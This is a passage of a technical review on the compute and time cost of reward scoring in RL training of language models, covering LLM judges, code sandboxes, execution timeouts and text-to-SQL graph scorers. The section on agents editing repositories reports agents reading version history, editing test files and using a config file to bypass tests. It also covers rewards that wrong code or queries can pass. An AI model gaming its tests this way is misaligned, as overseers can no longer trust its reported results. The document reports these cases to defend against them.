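| 70B scalar model | 90 s | 26% | 1.34× |
| 8B judge, 5,000 tokens | 225 s | 46% | 1.87× |
| 8B judge, 32 assessments of 500 tokens | 354 s | 58% | 2.36× |

The last row assumes that the judge processes each rollout once and reuses its key-value cache for all 32 assessments. Cutting the judge's output from 5,000 tokens to 500 would shorten the step from 485 to 281 seconds, making it 1.73 times as fast. Replacing the 500-token judge with a scalar model would save only another 11 seconds.

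Rollout length affects both generation and scoring time. Generation continues until the longest rollout finishes. In the RollPacker measurements, three quarters of the rollouts had no more than about 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest reached 16,000. A few very long rollouts add a lot to generation time but little to the total text the scorer processes, so they lower f. If all the rollouts get longer, a learned scorer also takes longer, while a rule that compares only final answers takes about the same time as before.

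When the policy acts in an environment, the environment also takes up part of each training step. In *ROLLART*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B policy on software-engineering tasks with a 7B reward model. A successful step took 366 seconds on average, of which generation took 54%, updates 23% and starting the environments 15%. Everything else, including scoring, took the remaining 8%. When environments failed to start properly, the average step grew to 513 seconds, so a faster scorer would have saved an even smaller share of the step.

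Scoring can also take the largest share of wall-clock time, as Tu, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CogEvol*, where they trained models to write slides and interactive web pages for teaching. For each web page, their reward program opens the page in a browser, operates its controls and takes screenshots. It then makes up to four calls to a 27B judge that can read images. With pages written by a 4B model, the browser stage took 7.5 seconds on average and the judge's calls took 33 to 38 seconds. A 27B model wrote longer and more complex pages, which took 13 seconds in the browser and 60 to 63 seconds with the judge.

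Scoring the 64 pages in each step took about 55 seconds for the 4B model's pages and 81 seconds for the 27B model's. If a step used its whole 120-second budget and nothing ran in parallel with scoring, scoring would take up 46% of the step for the 4B model and 68% for the 27B model. Faster scoring could then increase training throughput by a factor of at most 1.85 for the 4B model and 3.08 for the 27B model.

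Tu and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, and found that their mean latencies differed by under 5%, though in one setting the medians were further apart, at 38 and 42 seconds. Both judges have 27 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much time a smaller one would save. Because their speeds were similar, the team chose Qwen3.8-27B for its closer agreement with human ratings and its more consistent scores when it judged the same page again.

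Adding GPUs reduces the time needed to score a batch, but not below the time of the slowest single score, so one stalled call can delay the whole update. The CogEvol server sends a duplicate request if the judge hasn't replied after 32 seconds, and it uses whichever reply arrives first. With this method, 99% of requests finished within 82 seconds.

### Scoring while other rollouts are unfinished

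So far, scoring has started only after all the rollouts are complete. A training program can instead send each rollout to the scorer as soon as the policy finishes it. If the scorer has enough capacity to start on each rollout immediately, the last score arrives at

latest value of (time the rollout finishes + time to score it)

The policy update then starts at most one rollout's scoring time after generation ends, however many rollouts the batch contains. In the speed-up formula, f now covers only this delay. Speeding up scoring that overlaps with generation doesn't shorten the step.

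With less scoring capacity, a queue forms. Suppose the 8B judge in the example runs on one extra GPU and scores about 6 rollouts per second. If 90% of the rollouts finish at an even rate in the first 60 seconds, about 560 of them are waiting to be scored by then. The other 10% arrive slowly over the remaining 140 seconds, so the judge clears the queue by about the 164th second. After the last rollout finishes, the program waits about 3 seconds for a single judgement, compared with 21 seconds when eight GPUs score everything at the end.

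The judge can keep up with generation only because some rollouts take so long. If all 1,024 rollouts finished at an even rate over 60 seconds, about 660 would still be waiting to be scored when generation ended, and the judge would need another 108 seconds.

The policy can also generate the next batch while the judge scores the current one. Tu and colleagues' server allows this, with up to 128 pages in progress at once, but the policy then generates the next batch before it has been updated on the current one. Gao and colleagues avoid this overlap in RollPacker because training on rollouts from an older version of the policy can lower accuracy.

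*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins scoring before a rollout is complete. The paper trains agents that operate a computer from screenshots, and the policy's GPUs are idle while the computer carries out each click or keystroke. A 9B judge first writes a few lines about each action, recording which button or field the action hit and what changed on the screen. This needs only the action and the screenshots before and after it, so the judge can do it while later actions are running. Once the rollout is complete, the judge reads its notes, rechecks individual screenshots where needed, and gives its verdict.

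Wan and colleagues trained an 8B policy twice on each of three groups of tasks, once with all the judging at the end and once with the overlap. The table gives the time per round of interaction. Overhead is the time in each round not taken up by the policy's or the environment's own work, and most of it is spent waiting for the judge.

| Tasks | Round, judging at end | Round, overlapped | Overhead, judging at end | Overhead, overlapped |
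|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 61.0 s | 46.6 s | 24.1 s | 8.1 s |
| Impress presentations | 55.3 s | 48.0 s | 20.6 s | 9.4 s |
| Operating system | 59.2 s | 51.8 s | 10.2 s | 6.2 s |
| Average | 58.5 s | 48.8 s | 18.3 s | 7.9 s |

The average round became 1.20 times faster. Overhead had taken up 31% of the round, so removing all of it would have made the round 1.46 times faster. On the operating-system tasks, the round became 7.4 seconds shorter but overhead fell by only 4.0 seconds, so the rest of the gain came from something else, perhaps ordinary variation between runs. The times exclude the policy update, so the whole training step sped up by a smaller factor than the rounds in the table.

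The two-stage design affects throughput because a judge that has to read all the screenshots together, even a small and fast one, can't start until the last screenshot has been taken.

### Faster generation makes scoring matter again

If generation takes a share r of the step and becomes g times faster, while the other parts take as long as before, scoring's share rises to

new f = f / (1 − r + r/g)

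For the RollPacker measurements this gives:

| Task | Scoring's share as measured | Generation 2 times faster | Generation 4 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| Code | 13% | 19% | 26% |
| 7B judge | 7% | 11% | 15% |

Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they sped up generation with a method they call tail batching. In most steps, the program starts 25% more prompts than it needs and 25% more rollouts for each, then keeps the ones that finish first. It sets aside the prompts with very long answers and runs them together in a later step. In their coding example, four short steps preceded each long one.

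Tail batching made training of the 14B policy 1.48 times faster. The share of time spent scoring code, including the wait for programs that ran until their time limit, rose from 13% to nearly 22%. If scoring time had not changed, its share would have been about 19% (13% × 1.48). A faster scorer could then make training at most 1.28 times faster, compared with 1.15 times before tail batching.

Overlapping scoring with generation also becomes harder. Tail batching made the longest rollout in the short steps up to 8.9 times shorter, which leaves less time to score the other rollouts while it finishes. As generation gets faster, a scorer that once kept up easily can start to delay the update.

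### Three places to run the scorer

The scorer can run on the policy's GPUs, on its own GPUs, or on an outside service that supplies GPUs on demand. The example with eight GPUs and the 500-token judge shows how each choice affects training throughput.

When the models share GPUs and run one after another, all eight GPUs generate for 200 seconds, score for 21 and update the policy for 60, so the step takes 281 seconds. No GPU is set aside for the judge, but the judge can't score finished rollouts while the last few are still running.

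Sharing a GPU between the policy and the judge also leaves less memory for generation. An 80 GB GPU that holds an 8B policy in 16-bit precision has at most 64 GB left for the key-value cache. Keeping the judge's weights there as well reduces that to 48 GB. At 131 kB per token, the GPU can then hold about 183 rollouts of 2,000 tokens at a time, down from 244. If the cache fills up, the generation software pauses some rollouts and clears their cache, which slows generation. Keeping the judge in main memory during generation frees this space, and moving it takes about 0.3 seconds each way at 50 GB per second.

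Giving the judge its own GPU leaves seven for the policy. The judge no longer takes memory from the policy's cache, and it can score rollouts as they arrive. Generation takes between 200 and 229 seconds, nearer 200 if the length of the longest rollout determines the time and nearer 229 if the total amount of work does. After a 3-second wait for the last score, the update takes 69 seconds on seven GPUs. The whole step therefore takes 272 to 301 seconds, so a dedicated GPU may make the step faster or slower.

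Running the judge on an on-demand service lets the policy use all eight GPUs and still allows scoring to overlap with other work. The step takes about 263 seconds plus any network delay. The judge uses another 168 GPU-seconds on the service's hardware, which adds about 8% to the step's total GPU time.

| Placement | Memory on the policy's GPUs | Policy's key-value cache | Idle time | Step in the example |
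|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, in turns | Holds the judge while it scores | Smaller if the judge stays loaded during generation | GPUs with short rollouts wait for the longest | 281 s |
| Dedicated GPU | No judge | Full size | Judge's GPU waits between batches and during updates | 272–301 s |
| On-demand service | No judge | Full size | Service can give unused GPUs to other jobs | 263 s plus network delay |

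In 2024, Sheng and colleagues compared running PPO's four models on the same GPUs with splitting them across separate ones, using up to 128 Nvidia A100s. Sharing was fastest with 16 to 64 GPUs. With a 13B policy, a 70B critic and a 70B reward model, sharing outperformed the alternatives by an average of 44.8% on up to 64 GPUs.

Placing the models on separate GPUs mostly gave the highest throughput with 96 or 128 GPUs. Because the batch size was fixed, spreading each model over more GPUs left each GPU with less computation and relatively more communication. For 13B models on 128 GPUs, the best arrangement gave 64 GPUs to the policy, 32 to the critic and 16 each to the reference model and the reward model. When the critic and the reward model had 70B parameters each, the best arrangement for 128 GPUs kept the reward model with the policy and put only the critic on separate GPUs.

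These experiments may understate the benefit of separate GPUs for current training. Sheng and colleagues forced every response to the same length to make the comparison between systems fair. All the responses therefore finished together, so a separate scorer could not start on some while others were still being generated.

### Idle GPUs and shared judges

Dedicated scoring GPUs often have low utilisation. In Gao and colleagues' RollPacker tests, a GPU reserved for a 7B judge averaged about 22.6% utilisation because finished rollouts reached the judge in small batches. In the ROLLART software-engineering runs, Gao and colleagues reserved four of 32 H800s for a 7B reward model and measured 7.4% utilisation, equivalent to about 0.3 of a fully used GPU across the four.

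Low utilisation means that a smaller scorer on the same reserved GPUs would mainly add to their idle time. The smaller scorer would speed up training only if the team could then give some of those GPUs to the policy. The judge could not necessarily have run on a quarter or a tenth of the GPUs, though, because a judge's utilisation is low even while it writes, and rollouts that finish together briefly need extra capacity.

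RollPacker puts the judge on the policy's GPUs and runs both models at the same time using Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs share a GPU's computing units. In tests with a 7B policy, steps ran up to 1.25 times faster than when the models shared GPUs without the service. But the service doesn't fully isolate errors, so a fault in one program can affect the other.

The policy and the judge must also fit in GPU memory together. RollPacker offloads at least half of the judge's weights to main memory. Copying these weights to the GPU while computation continued made scoring up to 1.4 times faster than doing the two in turn. That comparison doesn't measure how much slower the judge was than one held entirely in GPU memory. Gao and colleagues describe the copying overhead as substantial, but accept it to leave more room for the policy's cache.

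These measures are part of RollPacker's reward scheduler, which also scores rollouts as they finish and stops slow test programs early. To measure the scheduler's effect, Gao and colleagues added their improvements one at a time to the existing system veRL and trained on a mixture of mathematics, coding and judged questions. The first two columns of figures give speed relative to veRL, and the other columns are calculated from those two.

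| Policy and maximum rollout length | With tail batching | With the reward scheduler added | Gain from the scheduler | Share of the original step saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 8,000 tokens | 1.30× | 2.01× | 1.55× | 27% |
| 14B, 16,000 tokens | 1.48× | 1.99× | 1.34× | 17% |
| 32B, 32,000 tokens | 2.21× | 2.48× | 1.12× | 5% |

The paper reports gains from the scheduler of 71% for the 7B policy and 27% for the 32B policy, but these figures are percentage points of veRL's speed. Compared with the system just before the scheduler was added, the gains are 55% and 12%. The gain shrinks as policy size and maximum length increase, as one would expect when generation takes a growing share of the step. Because size and length increase together, the results don't separate their effects.

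In the middle row, the scheduler saved 17% of the original step, even though scoring took at most 13% in the earlier measurements of the same 14B model. The mixture of tasks may have needed more scoring time than any single task, or the scheduler may have freed GPUs that veRL had reserved for the judge, in which case part of the gain came from faster generation.

In a separate comparison, scoring rollouts as they finished was faster than scoring them all at the end, by 1.48 times for the 7B policy, 1.35 times for the 14B and 1.18 times for the 32B. Overlapping scoring with generation therefore seems to account for most of the scheduler's benefit. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct throughout, so the speed-ups did not come from using a smaller one.

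### Scoring on demand

ROLLART sends rollouts to an on-demand service for scoring. Because the reward model is frozen, any copy of it can score any rollout, and the service can start or stop copies as demand changes.

Gao and colleagues tested this with three mathematics training jobs running at once, each with an 8B policy and a 7B reward model. Eight of the cluster's 16 H800 GPUs handled updates in both setups. In the local setup, four of the remaining GPUs generated rollouts and four ran the reward model. With the service, all eight remaining GPUs generated rollouts. Utilisation of the scoring GPUs rose from 6% to 88%, and the average time to generate and score a batch fell from 158 to 77 seconds.

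The second setup gave the policy twice as many GPUs for generation. That alone could have cut the time to about 79 seconds, so the reward model's speed probably contributed little to the improvement. The count of 16 GPUs also excludes the service's own, but those probably added little, since four GPUs at 6% utilisation do about as much work as 0.27 of a GPU at 88%.

Sending rollouts over the network added only 0.01 seconds per call on average and 2.1 seconds at most, with each call carrying up to 5.2 MB of data. A team without an on-demand service could get part of the same benefit by letting several training runs share a scoring GPU, as long as their rollouts don't all arrive at once.

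## Rewards from running code

When the policy writes code, the training program can score an answer by running tests on it. The tests run on CPUs, so they need almost no GPU memory, but the GPUs may still have to wait for the results.

### From answer to score

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The training program extracts the code from the answer, usually by searching for a marked code block. It sends the code to a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the system from faulty or malicious programs. The sandbox runs the function on test inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. If a test exceeds the time limit, the sandbox stops the program and the test counts as failed. The training program then computes a score and deletes the sandbox.

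| Stage | What happens | Main resources |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The training program finds the code in the answer | CPU, very briefly |
| Sandbox start | The system fetches the software the code needs and sets up the isolated environment | Network and disk for fetching, CPU for setup |
| Tests | The code runs on the test inputs | CPU and ordinary memory |
| Timeout | The sandbox stops code that has run too long | CPU and memory until it stops |
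| Score | The sandbox sends back the results | Network, for a small message |

None of these stages needs a GPU unless the tested code uses one. But once the policy has generated its last rollout, its GPUs are idle until the remaining tests finish, and adding GPUs doesn't speed up the tests.

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of tests passed as the score, so a function that passes three of four gets 0.75. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, gives 1 if the code passes and 0 if it doesn't. All-or-nothing scoring lets the sandbox stop at the first failure, whereas partial credit requires it to run every test. The difference can be large when the time limit applies to each test separately, as in RollPacker. With a limit of 30 seconds per test, a function that never finishes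 would take 300 seconds to fail ten tests run one after another, but 30 seconds if the sandbox stopped at the first failure.

### Slow programs and time limits

If there are enough CPUs to run every program at once, scoring the batch takes as long as the slowest program. In RollPacker's coding task, Gao and colleagues found that about 5% of prompts hit the 30-second limit. With 128 prompts per step, and assuming the timeouts are independent, all but about one step in 700 would include at least one 30-second run. This helps explain why scoring grew to nearly 22% of training time once generation was faster.

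With fewer CPUs, slow programs also delay the others. If 973 of 1,024 programs finish in 1 second and the other 51 run for 30 seconds, those 51 use 61% of the total CPU time. On 64 CPUs, the batch then takes at least 39 seconds, compared with 16 seconds if every program took 1 second. On 128 CPUs it takes at least 30 seconds, and adding more CPUs can't reduce that.

Many correct programs finish long before the limit. Gao and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each test, using the times of earlier correct answers:

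limit = min(max(2 s, 1.5 × longest time taken by a correct answer so far), 30 s)

If the slowest correct answer so far took 4 seconds, the limit is 6 seconds, and a program stuck in a loop fails 24 seconds sooner than it would with a 30-second limit. If the slowest took 0.3 seconds, the limit is the 2-second minimum, and if it took 25 seconds, the limit is the 30-second maximum. With a 7B policy, the adaptive limit made generation and scoring together 1.6 times faster on average.

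However, a tight limit rejects correct programs that are slow. With a limit of 6 seconds, a correct program that needs 7 seconds scores zero. It would have passed if an earlier correct answer had taken 5 seconds, because the limit would then have been 7.5 seconds. A program can also run slowly because other work is using the same CPU, which is one reason Gao and colleagues allow 50% extra time.

Under GRPO, the effect of wrongly rejecting a correct but slow program depends on the other answers in the group. If it was the only correct answer, all the scores are zero and the prompt contributes no update. If there were faster correct answers, the update makes the slow method less likely, which may be acceptable when speed matters. Gao and colleagues don't report how many correct programs their limit rejected. But validation scores with the whole RollPacker system were nearly the same as with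 ordinary training, so such errors probably did little harm overall.

### Agents that edit whole repositories

A coding agent may run commands and edit files for many minutes before it finishes. Its sandbox must contain the whole project and its dependencies, and must stay open while the policy generates each action. *SANDMAN* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that Amazon built for this. When the agent stops, the training program extracts the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a clean copy of the project in a second sandbox, and runs the tests there.

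In two weeks the service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. Demand was very uneven. One group of runs averaged 1.8 creation requests per second but reached 132 in a single second when two of its runs started together. Such bursts can overload the services that place sandboxes on machines and assign network addresses, even when many CPUs are free.

Yan and colleagues tested this by creating 1,000 sandboxes at 10 per second. The default scheduler put up to 65 of them on one machine, and 254 failed to get an address at the first attempt. When the team limited each machine to three sandboxes, none failed, and the time for 99% of sandboxes to be ready fell from 57 to 8 seconds.

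Each sandbox starts from an image, a package of the files and software for one task. For tasks with images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB, creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. Du and colleagues reduced downloads by fetching parts of an image only when the sandbox reads them. Across 100 images, network traffic fell by 93%, to 1.59 GB, and disk writes fell by 92%, to 5.29 GB.

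Amazon's sandboxes normally reserve two virtual CPUs and 8 GiB of ordinary memory each. At that size, 1,024 sandboxes reserve 8 TiB of memory and fill 49 of the cluster's smaller-memory servers. A sample of 198 sandboxes used, on average, 10.5% of the CPU capacity and 1.9% of the memory they reserved. Even so, Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs in the same runs.

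The tests are also a small part of the time an agent takes on average. Du and colleagues measured 3,699 training trials, each covering one attempt at a task:

| Stage | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Share of mean trial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox setup | 21.6 s | 7.7 s | 275.2 s | 2.3% |
| Agent setup | 4.2 s | 4.0 s | 8.4 s | 0.5% |
| Agent's work | 840.5 s | 708.4 s | 2,801.1 s | 91.3% |
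| Verification | 35.9 s | 4.1 s | 928.5 s | 3.9% |
| Other | 20.3 s | 8.1 s | 965.5 s | 2.2% |

Instant verification would make the average trial only 1.04 times faster. But one trial in a hundred needs more than 15 minutes of verification, so a batch of 256 would contain two or three of these on average. If the policy update had to wait for all of them, verification could delay it by far more than the average verification time. Du and colleagues avoid most of this delay by starting new rollouts without waiting for the rest of the batch. The part of the system that updates the policy still spent 40.8% of its time waiting for rollouts with one agent program and 66.1% with another, mostly because the agents' own work takes so long.

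Yan and colleagues found that testing took a larger share of step time when they traced the rollouts that the policy update was waiting for. Running the tests took 8% to 11% of step time with one set of tests per rollout and 38% with two. Waiting for a new test sandbox took another 4.5% to 6.8%.

Keeping test sandboxes ready cut the median wait from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds but reserved 2.46 times as much CPU time for sandboxes. It didn't clearly speed up training in three pairs of runs. After the first step, steps were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer. Other rollouts continue during the wait, so reducing it may not shorten the step.

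### When the tests give the wrong answer

Running code shows only whether it passes particular tests under particular conditions, so code that passes may still be incorrect. For example, a function that returns the last item of a list will pass tests for finding the largest number if every test list is in ascending order. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-A1* that even carefully prepared benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per question, too few to reliably distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones that happen to pass.

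Their remedy is to train a second model that earns rewards by writing tests the policy's code fails. The training program runs each new test on a known correct solution and discards any test the solution can't run. Policies trained this way matched or outperformed those trained on human-written tests.

However, scoring with better tests takes more compute and GPU memory. In this setup, the scorer may run each program on 40 new tests as well as those that earlier programs failed. The model that writes the tests is as large as the policy and is also being trained. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 7B test writer needs about 112 GB of GPU memory before activations, whereas ordinary tests need almost none.

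An agent with access to the whole project can also get around the tests. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues recorded agents looking up information in the project's version history (incidence 4.6% to 20.5%) and editing test files (2.4% to 19.4%). They now hide the history while the agent works and withhold the tests until it has finished. Yan and colleagues restore the official tests in the second sandbox and discard changes to test configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

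Correct code can fail because of the conditions it runs under. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference patches, the known fixes for tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The results for 15 of them changed with the execution conditions, and 11 of those changed when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic.

Failures caused by the execution environment do more harm to GRPO training when they affect only some of the rollouts in a group. If a task always fails because its tests need a network connection, all its rollouts score zero, so the computation is wasted but the policy learns nothing false. If a busy machine makes only some of the rollouts fail, the update treats those failures as differences in the quality of the code.

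A check before training removes some of these tasks. Yan and colleagues run each task's tests once on the reference patch, which should pass, and once on the unchanged project, which should fail. In two tasks the unchanged project passed, so an agent could have earned the reward by doing nothing. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 hours of sandbox time per task, or 30 to 70 hours for 500 tasks.

### Rewards for fast code

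Measurement conditions matter much more when the score depends on how fast the code runs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write correct, fast programs and compared the programs' running times with those of human solutions. When they reran unchanged code on the training machines, its rank among the human solutions moved by an average of 41.2 percentage points. Those machines were also generating rollouts and coordinating the run, so the time available to a program varied.

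The original tests made the problem worse because they took only 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change a program's rank. Chambon and colleagues added tests with larger inputs and moved execution to a separate CPU cluster where programs don't compete for the same resources. With their chosen ranking method, scores then varied by only about 3 points between repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions differed by 47 points on average. They also tried to correct the noisy times after measurement by predicting the cluster's times from those on the training machines, but the predictions were worse than using the average.

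They then counted how often a single answer was correct and at least as fast as the top 30% of human solutions. For a 7B model, the rate rose from 7.7% with ordinary correctness rewards to 19.1% with the best training method. For a 32B model, it rose from 13.7% to 30.9%. Simply adding average running time to the reward raised the rate by only 0.6 points. The best method also changed the reward formula and the GRPO settings, so its gains don't measure the value of accurate timing alone. Still, a team that wants to reward speed should budget for dedicated CPUs rather than use spare ones on its GPU servers.

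Strict time limits also reward speed, because slow programs fail. But Chambon and colleagues warn that badly chosen limits can remove the learning signal, for example, when every program in a group times out.

### Scoring code without running it

Since execution is slow and can be wrong, a cheaper check might do as well. Ouyang and colleagues compared five rewards:

- Format: 1 if the training program can extract code from the answer.
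- Syntax: 1 if the code is valid Python.
- Static checking: the score out of 10 from Pylint, a program that looks for likely errors and poor style without running the code, divided by 10.
- Similarity: how closely the code resembles a reference solution in its text and structure.
- Execution: the share of tests passed.

The researchers trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on 1,438 hard programming problems, for up to 719 steps on one Nvidia H200 GPU. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write text token by token. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill it in over a fixed number of steps.

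Training Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.06 times as long with execution rewards as with format and syntax rewards, and training Seed-Coder took 1.93 times as long. With static-checking or similarity rewards, training took about as long as with the simplest rewards. Waiting for the sandbox probably doesn't account for all of the extra time with execution, because the reward also affected the length of the models' answers. For the diffusion models, generation took so long that training time varied by less than 10% between reward types.

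The next table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, before training and after training with two of the rewards. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. The averages give equal weight to HumanEval, another set (MBPP), versions of both with extra tests, and the harder LiveCodeBench.

| Model | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, static checking | HumanEval, execution | Average, before | Average, static checking | Average, execution |
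|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 | 85.4 | 91.5 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8 | 85.4 | 84.8 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2 | 67.7 | 59.1 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 52.2 |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1 | 73.8 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 61.4 | 59.4 |

Static checking did better than execution on three of the four models, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that it is a strong alternative. The evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because each result comes from a single training run and Seed-Coder's gain on HumanEval is only one additional problem solved. Static checking halved the training time for Qwen2.5-Coder, but the model then solved five fewer HumanEval problems than before training, whereas it solved five more after training with execution. The strongest evidence for static checking comes from Dream-Coder, which improved on all five benchmarks.

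Scores from the rewards that don't run code also levelled off sooner, but that doesn't show the code was correct. A tidy function that returns the wrong number can get a perfect Pylint score, so the score can stop rising while many answers are still wrong. Very simple rewards can even make a model worse. DiffuCoder's HumanEval result fell from 65.2% to 49.4% after training with the syntax reward.

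Checks that don't run the code may be more useful early in training. In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues started with the format reward, then moved to syntax, static checking and finally execution, switching whenever the policy's recent average reward passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 72.6% across the five benchmarks, the same as when it was trained with the execution reward throughout. Switching could save time because only the last stage needs the sandbox, but they report training times only for runs with a single reward.

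A language model can also predict what would happen if the code ran. Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPER*, did this to train an 8B model to write scripts that install the software a project needs. Running such scripts safely requires a separate container for each one, and they cite earlier work that ran up to 512 containers at once. They instead gave GPT-4.1 the script and information about the project. GPT-4.1 predicted whether the script would finish without an error and how many import problems, such as missing packages, would remain. The reward was:

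- −1 if the answer contained no script
- 0 if GPT-4.1 predicted an error
- otherwise max(1 − predicted import problems / 100, 0)

A script that GPT-4.1 expected to finish with 12 import problems scored 0.88. This reward uses no memory on the team's GPUs because OpenAI runs the judge, but each score requires a paid call to a large model.

Kovrigin and colleagues evaluated the trained models by running their scripts on 329 projects, most of which they had also used in training. The original model set up an average of 2.6 projects per attempt, and the model trained with predicted rewards set up 11.8. Supervised training on scripts from a larger model raised the average to 13.0, or to 19 when followed by reinforcement learning. On 420 other projects, reinforcement learning alone raised the number set up in at least one of five attempts from 32 to 77. The predicted rewards were therefore accurate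 enough to teach a skill that carried over to new projects.

The best model still depended on running some code, because Kovrigin and colleagues had run the larger model's scripts and kept only those that finished without an error. They didn't train a comparison model with rewards from real execution, although they expect those rewards would have worked better.

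## Three kinds of reward compared on text-to-SQL

Text-to-SQL means turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. A training program can score a generated query by running it, by giving it to a learned reward model, or by comparing its structure with that of a known correct query. In *Graph-Reward-SQL*, Weng, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the same policies with each kind of reward and measured the time and GPU memory needed for scoring, as well as the quality of the trained policies.

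### Scoring a query by its result

An execution reward runs the generated query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. Weng and colleagues used four levels: 1 for the right result, −0.3 for a wrong result, −0.6 for a query that fails while running (for example, because it names a column that doesn't exist) and −1 for invalid SQL.

Scoring a query by executing it takes no GPU memory, which helps teams with little hardware. *CogniSQL-R1-Zero* (Gajjar, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 7B model on four 40 GB GPUs, with rewards based only on execution and a check of the answer's format. The policy alone needs about 112 GB of the 160 GB available, so a large reward model would not have fitted beside it.

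As with unit tests, a wrong query can pass by chance. If nobody in the database is exactly 34, the conditions "age > 34" and "age >= 34" select the same people. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) tested 1,814 queries with realistic bugs in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*. An execution reward based on one database gave full reward to 29.5% of them. Also running the queries on hidden, altered copies of the database cut this to 16.8% without rejecting any of 2,847 correct queries. In training, the copies added only about 1 ms of CPU time per rollout.

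A right-or-wrong reward based on execution also gives a near miss the same score as nonsense. In an example from *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a query that looks for students whose gender is "Female" when the database stores "F" gets zero, just as a completely invented query does. A query that joins an unnecessary table but still returns the right count gets full marks.

### How the graph scorer works

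The graph scorer compares the generated query with the reference query without running either. It needs the database's schema (the list of tables and columns) but none of the data. Weng and colleagues took its design from *FuncEvalGMN* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which used it to evaluate SQL rather than to train models.

1. Apache Calcite, an open-source tool for processing queries, turns each query into a tree of operations, such as reading a table, filtering its rows or joining it to another table. Calcite also reorders operations and removes redundant ones, so queries that do the same thing in different words often get similar trees.
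2. The scorer adds links that show the order of the clauses and where the query uses the same column more than once. Each tree is now a graph.
3. Each node gets a vector of numbers. The scorer encodes table and column names character by character, because ordinary word vectors would make "kid" and "child" look nearly the same, and a query with the wrong name fails.
4. A small neural network, called a graph matching network, updates the vectors several times. Each node receives information from its neighbours and from a comparison with the other query's nodes.
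5. The network combines the nodes of each graph into a single vector, h.

The comparison in step 4 is a weighted sum of differences, where r is a node's current vector:

comparison for node v = sum over nodes u in the other graph of weight(u, v) × (r(v) − r(u))

The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the most similar nodes. If v has a close counterpart in the other query, most of the weight falls on a difference near zero. If it has none, the comparison is large, and this affects the final vector. The score is the negative distance between the two final vectors:

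score = −‖h(generated) − h(reference)‖

Identical vectors score 0, and the score falls as the vectors move apart. A nearly correct query can therefore score higher than one that is far from correct, even if both return wrong results.

Weng and colleagues compared this scorer with execution and with a scalar reward model built from DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. They trained the reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect queries and put the reference query in its prompt. They also tested two programs that match trees node by node and have no learned parameters. One uses Calcite's operator trees, and the other uses syntax trees, which follow the query's wording more closely.

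### Time and memory per query

The team measured scoring time during one pass of PPO over the training questions in Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset, and averaged it over the samples.

| Reward | Parameters | Scoring time per query | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | None | 1.088 s | None |
| Learned reward model | 1.35 billion | 0.095 s | 9,304 MB |
| Graph scorer | 3.99 million | 0.023 s | 83 MB |

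The graph scorer was 47 times as fast as execution and 4 times as fast as the reward model, and it used less than a hundredth of the reward model's memory. The reward model has 337 times as many parameters as the graph scorer, so the difference in speed is much smaller than the difference in size, presumably because parsing the queries and building the graphs takes time however small the network is.

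The reward model's weights take up only about 2.7 GB of the 9,304 MB it uses, since it has 1.35 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. A key-value cache could account for most of the rest. A scalar model doesn't need one, but some software stores it by default. At the PPO settings' batch size of 32 and maximum length of 1,024 tokens, this model's cache would take about 6.4 GB. If the cache is the cause, switching it off would remove most of the excess and reduce the graph scorer's memory advantage from a factor of 112 to perhaps 40.

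The saving is also small next to the roughly 107 GB that a 6.7B policy needs in training.

### Results for the trained policies

Weng and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-Coder models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, on Spider questions after supervised fine-tuning on other text-to-SQL examples. They tested the trained models on 1,034 Spider questions and 1,534 from BIRD, a harder dataset with messier databases. For Spider, a query had to return the same result as the reference query on many variants of the database, which rules out most chance matches. BIRD has no such variants, so they used the original databases.

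The next table shows the policies' average accuracy on the two datasets and each scorer's AUC on labelled pairs of queries. AUC is the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Reward | AUC, Spider pairs | AUC, BIRD pairs | 1.3B policy | 6.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
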